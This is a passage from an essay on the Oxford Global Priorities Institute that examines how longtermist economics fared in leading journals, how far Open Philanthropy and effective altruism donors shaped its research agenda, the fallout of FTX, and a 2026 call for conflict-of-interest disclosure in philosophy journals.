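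Some speakers at GPI's 2023 workshop tried to work within these limits. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan offered economists a list of research ideas to "adopt", all meant to test whether some policies have very long-run effects that can already be estimated. This would turn a longtermist claim into the sort of causal question that journals tend to publish. But Ina Jäntgen argued at the same workshop that the usual methods for studying long-run effects are poorly suited to showing that an effect persists.

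The evidence for Noy and Noy's explanation is mixed. They cite a survey by Andre and Falk in which most economists wanted more interdisciplinary and risky research, and more work on important questions even if that meant less causal precision. This dissatisfaction with the profession's standards doesn't establish that editors reject longtermist papers.

Noy and Noy's climate example is more concrete. In William Nordhaus's well-known model, as they present it, the share of world output lost equals 0.00236 times the square of the warming in degrees, so three degrees costs about 2% of output and six degrees only 8.5%. The model includes no uncertainty about the multiplier and no chance of a catastrophe, which they blame on the demand for tractable mathematics. They acknowledge that other economists have modelled climate catastrophes since the 1970s, but find most of the conclusions too limited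 to be useful.

On AI, they point out that prominent economists had written papers that took longtermist assumptions seriously, but that all the examples they list were still working papers or book chapters in 2022. This is probably their best evidence, because these economists had no trouble publishing other work. Still, many of the papers were recent, and economics journals are slow to publish.

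Noy and Noy also consider simpler explanations: economists may not have heard of longtermism, or may follow the interests of governments and funders. They accept that most economists have not heard of it, but doubt that exposure alone would be enough. They also think most would choose a paper in a top-five journal over a large grant. They give no data for either claim.

### What the leading journals published

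As a rough check, four of the 43 economics papers on GPI's closing list appeared in the top five economics journals: Millner on discounting (2020), Jones on population decline (2022), Eden on discounting (2023) and Harstad on conservation (2023). None of the four has an author from GPI's staff. GPI's philosophers, by contrast, had nine papers in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. Part of the difference may be that the top economics journals are harder to get into, but GPI also had far fewer economists than philosophers.

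The four papers do little to refute Noy and Noy, who expect economists to do well on abstract theory about the long run. Noy and Noy even cite Jones's result, that economic growth cannot continue indefinitely while the population shrinks, as an example of the profession at its best. Longtermists care about growth and discount rates, but these are also standard topics in economics. Economists can accept Jones's result, or argue about discount rates, without believing that the far future matters more than the present.

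Jones's 2024 article on AI and existential risk appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, which is outside the top five journals but is a sister journal of one of them. A year later, Shakked Noy wrote that the chapter had held up well. Research on AI had grown enormously, Noy said, but most of it was short-term or backward-looking, and interest in longtermist perspectives showed "no sign of penetrating the top journals". Given Jones's article, that seems a little too strong, unless "top" means only the five. But the article isn't clear evidence of longtermist interest, because weighing economic growth against a risk of death is a familiar problem in economics and matters even to people who care only about those alive today.

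Work closer to longtermism has mostly appeared elsewhere. The *Annual Review of Economics* has since published Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth under transformative AI, one of the unpublished papers on Noy and Noy's list. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's "Existential Risk and Growth" was still a working paper when GPI closed, about five years after Aschenbrenner's first version. The Texas group published its population projections in *PLOS One*, a general science journal. Alexandrie and Eden found that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. Their paper became a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*. According to Noy and Noy, many economists associate book chapters with work that good journals would not take.

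## Did effective altruism money set the research agenda?

Private donors gave GPI the millions of pounds it needed to hire postdocs, host visitors and run workshops. Its largest known donor was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation is also the main funder of effective altruism, so it is fair to ask whether the academic field exists because the movement paid for it.

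There is good evidence that effective altruism donors did not dictate GPI's conclusions, but other suspicions are harder to dismiss. Donors may have chosen which questions got staff and events. Their money may have drawn young scholars towards those questions, whatever answers the scholars reached. Oxford's name may also have given academic standing to a view that the donors already held.

### The money

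In its 2018–19 report, the Global Priorities Institute said it had received £2.5 million in grants from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from other private donors, whom it did not name. Open Philanthropy had by then supplied slightly less than half of this money. The foundation lists six awards to GPI, totaling about $17.6 million.

| Date | Amount | Purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018, enlarged August 2019 | $3.11 million (£2.41 million) | General support over five years |
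| April 2020 | $3.30 million | General support, mainly for more early-career fellows |
| June 2021 | $3.33 million (£2.39 million) | General support over four years |
| August 2022 | $2.30 million (£2.01 million) | General support over two years |
| February 2023 | $2.51 million (£2.07 million) | Operational costs |
| October 2023 | $3.08 million (£2.40 million) | Operational costs (two grants) |

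The 2018 grant is essentially the £2.5 million that GPI reported, so adding the two would count the same money twice. GPI gave no funding figures in its update for 2021, so Open Philanthropy's share of the later budget is unclear. Vivalt said funding was never as concentrated as it appears from the foundation's list, because there were other donors and a grant could pay for work many years ahead. The four-year grant of June 2021 would have run out about the time GPI closed, but GPI gave no reason for closing.

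General support leaves the recipient free to choose its own projects. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute*, GPI planned to spend the first grant on three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visiting researchers and seminars. So the foundation knew it was paying for seminars as well as research. In 2020, Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount by pooling its members' judgements. In February 2023, Open Philanthropy paid GPI through Effective Ventures, an umbrella organisation that grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central bodies. According to Open Philanthropy, that October's money went partly through Effective Ventures and partly through the university.

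The foundation and GPI also had personal ties. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2018 and 2021 grants for the foundation, is a philosopher who argued in a 2013 thesis that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important. Beckstead had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012 with William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Michelle Hutchinson, and Hutchinson later helped set up GPI. So the person assessing GPI for its main donor was an old ally of the people asking for the money. This makes influence hard to trace. Philosophers from the same small circle had probably helped to form the donor's views, so the donor had little need to press them on GPI.

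### What the critics argue

Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, argues that longtermism attracted rich backers because it suits them, which would not require any donor to interfere. Longtermists measure well-being from an abstract, impartial standpoint. Crary argues that nobody can recognise injustices such as racism from there, because understanding them takes knowledge of their history and of the institutions that sustain them. Longtermists therefore look for remedies within the existing economy. When MacAskill and Ord write about climate change, for example, they discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international emissions schemes, but hardly mention the deep social change that Crary thinks necessary and that billionaires would dislike.

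Donors can see themselves as humanity's rescuers rather than as people who profit from an unjust system. Their foundations are tax-exempt and answer to almost nobody for how they shape public life. Crary accepts that many longtermists are sincere, which makes the argument more plausible, because donors need only fund sincere people whose ideas they like.

Crary makes a serious argument about the movement but says little about GPI. Most of the evidence comes from popular books and the movement's finances. Crary does cite GPI's working paper on strong longtermism to show that MacAskill defends a stronger view to academics than to the public.

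GPI's record fits Crary's account only in part. In 2020–21 it ran a year-long pilot to test whether to expand its research into politics and institutions. Its researchers asked how democracies could represent future generations, and whether social change has thresholds that undermine effective altruism's preference for neglected causes. Another group discussed social justice and longtermism. GPI was evidently willing to think about politics, but none of the topics it listed from the pilot concerned the economic system that had made its donors rich.

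*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) provides much more documentary evidence. Gleiberman followed the movement's online discussions for four years without taking part, and analysed 4,836 texts, including 1,197 from three community forums. The study also traced changes to organisations' websites, including deleted pages, and tracked money passing between the organisations. Gleiberman did not interview members, expecting them to be less candid with a researcher than with each other.

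Gleiberman concludes that effective altruism had two messages. Leaders told the public and new recruits about global poverty, while committed members concentrated on AI and the risk of human extinction. Words like "doing good" covered both, so a recruit could move from one to the other by small steps. When asked in 2018 about a fundraising group he had helped to run, Jonas Vollmer said it put the long-term future first but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

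Gleiberman's chronology suggests that the founders held longtermist views before the money arrived, although journalists often described longtermism as a late turn encouraged by Silicon Valley money. Gleiberman shows that Ord was already working with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk", by 2004, and that MacAskill and Beckstead were promoting the subject by about 2010. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only in 2016. Gleiberman adds that a small leadership then kept its own priorities dominant, partly through its influence over grants.

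Gleiberman names GPI among the organisations that supply the effective altruism movement with "intellectual capital". But the charge of telling insiders and outsiders different things does not fit GPI well, because it announced its longtermist focus in a public report.

Thorstad is concerned with how few people control the money. In practice, much depends on what a handful of donors consider worth funding, although effective altruists say they choose causes by reason and evidence. Drawing on Roman and Gilded Age philanthropy, Thorstad argues that donors are reluctant to criticise the institutions that made them rich. They also tend to apply methods from their own industries in fields where those methods may not work.

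Richard Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to effective altruism, replied under Thorstad's summary that critics should show which other causes deserve the money before speculating about bias. He said that anyone can be accused of bias this way, and that one might as easily claim that a humanities professor faces social pressure to think badly of billionaires. Another commenter argued that conflicts of interest matter more for donors, who often rely on private information and explain little, than for philosophers, whose arguments readers can check on the page. By that standard, GPI's papers need less suspicion than the decisions about whom to fund.

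The direction of the donors' bias is also unclear. A third commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded work against mass incarceration and for vaguely left-wing macroeconomic policy, though most effective altruists had little interest in either.

### Conclusions and questions

Donors do not appear to have dictated GPI's conclusions. GPI employed Thorstad and circulated his criticisms of longtermism in 2021 and 2022. After the first of these appeared, Open Philanthropy made three more awards to GPI, in August 2022, February 2023 and October 2023. A paper that GPI highlighted in 2019 defended a limited form of discounting, on which people may care less about distant generations for the same reason they may favour their own relatives. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) put longtermism first, but its topics included whether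 longtermism is true and whether humanity's continued existence is good or bad.

This would not satisfy Crary. Most of GPI's internal critics, including Thorstad, argued about probabilities, decision rules and the size of the future, which longtermists already considered the right topics. A philosopher who thought the whole method misguided would have found less to do there. Researchers can be free to disagree about the answers even when others have a good deal of control over which questions they study.

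The timing suggests that GPI chose longtermism on its own. Open Philanthropy made its first grant in February 2018 as part of its general support for effective altruism, and GPI settled on longtermism later that year. By June 2021, Open Philanthropy was describing its support as a way to enlarge the community of people studying humanity's long-run future, so its stated purpose narrowed after GPI's focus did. But GPI's founders knew Beckstead's views and would need another grant, so they could have taken the funder's interests into account without being told to.

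GPI was also open about wanting guidance from the movement. In its plans for 2022, it worried that its work would become too "ivory-tower", serving academics at the expense of people who practise effective altruism. It intended to put its researchers in closer touch with "key people" who made practical decisions about the movement's priorities, "for the purpose of steering GPI research". It did not say whether these people included donors, but anyone setting those priorities probably had some influence over grants. GPI also relied on the movement for recruits and had just moved into a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

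This is the clearest evidence of outside influence on GPI's questions, and it comes from GPI itself. The influence is as proper as a medical institute asking doctors what they need to know, but such an institute would usually also hear from people outside the profession. The plan mentions no similar effort to let sceptics of effective altruism steer the research.

### The new agendas of 2024

In 2024 GPI issued new agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology, which gave more space to AI and psychology than in 2019. They also left out several economics topics, for which GPI refers readers to an older version.

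Vivalt gave the mundane explanation that GPI had hired a few people in AI and psychology, and that researchers at other universities had brought in their own interests. The agendas were mainly for those outside researchers, and GPI spent nearly two years on them, partly in working groups that explored whether a topic was promising. This is plausible, but the hiring explains less than it seems to, because GPI chose whom to hire.

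Changes in Open Philanthropy's funding partly fit the change in GPI's agendas. In August 2022, about when work on the agendas began, the foundation placed its grant to GPI under global catastrophic risks, a programme that includes AI. Previous grants had come under "Other Areas". But the foundation had cared about AI since 2016, and if its preferences had been decisive, AI should have had a larger place in the 2019 agenda. A simpler explanation is that researchers everywhere became more interested in AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The funder's preferences explain the interest in psychology even less well, because GPI had planned to build links with psychologists before the grant changed category, and psychology is not an obvious priority for a programme on catastrophes.

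Vivalt conceded that money had become tighter and that this affected some decisions at the margin, but she denied that it was why GPI ran no fellowship in 2024. She said that the programme took a huge amount of researchers' time and that most of its benefit came from the best few participants, so GPI could run it less often and select more strictly.

### Young scholars and Oxford's name

The money very probably drew young scholars towards GPI's questions, since that was one of its purposes. Besides the summer programme, GPI awarded a doctoral scholarship in each discipline in 2020–21 and ran an essay prize for master's students in philosophy. Such offers matter especially in philosophy, where even excellent young researchers often fail to find a permanent job. Chappell has argued that this is one of the best reasons to fund research institutes, because a postdoc there can keep a promising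 person in the profession until a permanent post comes up. This also gives the funder power over what that person studies in the meantime. Nobody has published data on how many scholars would have chosen the same questions without the money, or how many dropped them afterwards.

Academic standing was part of the plan from the beginning. Introducing an interview with Hutchinson, 80,000 Hours (2017) compared GPI's project with the rise of neoliberalism, whose leaders had invested heavily in training academics to develop their ideas. 80,000 Hours hoped that academics would improve effective altruist ideas and help them spread gradually through society. Oxford's name could draw attention to GPI's researchers, but it could not get their papers through peer review, and the journals that accepted them had no obvious stake in the movement's success. GPI's lectures and workshops owed more of their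 prestige to the university, and to that extent the critics are right.

### All research funding selects topics

GPI's defenders can reply that every funder influences what gets researched. The Leverhulme Trust funded work on longtermism at Bristol and presumably turned down other projects to do so. Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, points to the Mellon Foundation, which decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants and has, in Kumar's words, "a virtual monopoly on humanities funding". Some academics say they have had to twist their research to fit Mellon's priority. Biopolitical Philosophy's *UnKoch My Philosophy Department* (2025) attacks philanthropy from the other political direction, accusing billionaires of funding neoliberal ideas that harm disabled people.

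Chappell explains that a donor with a mission might prefer an institute to a university department because professors can work on whatever they like. An institute can hire people for their interest in its subject and put them in the same building, where they may end up writing papers together. An endowed chair is riskier, because a department could use the money to appoint whoever it would have hired anyway. But Chappell thinks effective altruist funders take this preference too far and neglect individual academics who do general work in ethics, arguing that the best interested philosopher outside an institute is probably better than the last person it hires. Chappell discloses being one of these academics and having received grants from such funders.

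The defence shows that GPI was not unusual in having funders with priorities, but those priorities may still have done harm. The risk depends heavily on how many other funders support the subject. If there are several, a philosopher turned down by one can apply to another. In longtermism, a few donors with similar views supplied much of the money, so the field was more likely to share their blind spots.

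### FTX and the rules on disclosure

Dependence on a few donors also carries the more ordinary risk that their money will run out. This happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, partly through a charity called the FTX Future Fund. Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022) reported that the Future Fund's staff, among them MacAskill and Beckstead, had resigned and expected many promised grants to go unpaid. The threatened projects included philosophical work on AI, effective altruism and the long-term future. According to a Reuters report relayed by the Longterm Wiki, Korbinian Kettnaker had to leave a doctoral programme at Cambridge when the money stopped, and other academics were trying to pay their grants back.

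There is no good evidence that GPI itself received an FTX grant. Daily Nous does not name it among the affected projects, and Crary does not list it among the recipients, though neither list is complete. Indirect support is harder to rule out. FTX's Future Fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which belonged to the same umbrella organisation as the Forethought Foundation. Forethought paid stipends at GPI's 2022 summer school, but there is no evidence that the money came from FTX.

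In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose conflicts of interest. Its main target is money from AI companies, not GPI or effective altruism. The central proposal, reproduced in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026), would require authors to declare financial interests, such as grants, consultancies and investments, and unpaid ties, such as free access to a company's models or a close personal relationship with an employee. According to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), O'Connor thinks the links between philosophy and industry have grown much closer in the past five years.

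O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, compare the danger to the tobacco industry's influence on science. A company can fund honest research on questions that distract from its product. They mention Open Philanthropy only in a list of private funders, with Koch, Mellon and Templeton, whose arrival did not lead philosophers to develop proper disclosure rules. The tobacco comparison fits such a foundation less well, since it has no product to protect. But critics of longtermism have the same mechanism in mind, in which a funder shapes a literature by choosing its questions.

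About 170 people had signed the letter when they wrote. Kumar accepts the case for disclosure, and says the letter would apply it to all externally funded research. But Kumar thinks most philosophers already lean heavily against AI, and fears that disclosure will lead to informal punishment of those who take industry money. In reply to a similar worry, Callender said that the two of them were asking only for transparency.

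How much such a rule would have revealed about GPI depends on whether it covers travel that somebody else paid for. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who works on technology, raised this question about conference trips in the discussion under O'Connor and Callender's post. O'Connor thought that disclosure policies typically cover such gifts, but Lin replied that neither *Science* nor *Nature* mentions travel in its policy. On O'Connor's view, a doctoral student who wrote about longtermism after a month at GPI's expense would have to say so in the published paper.
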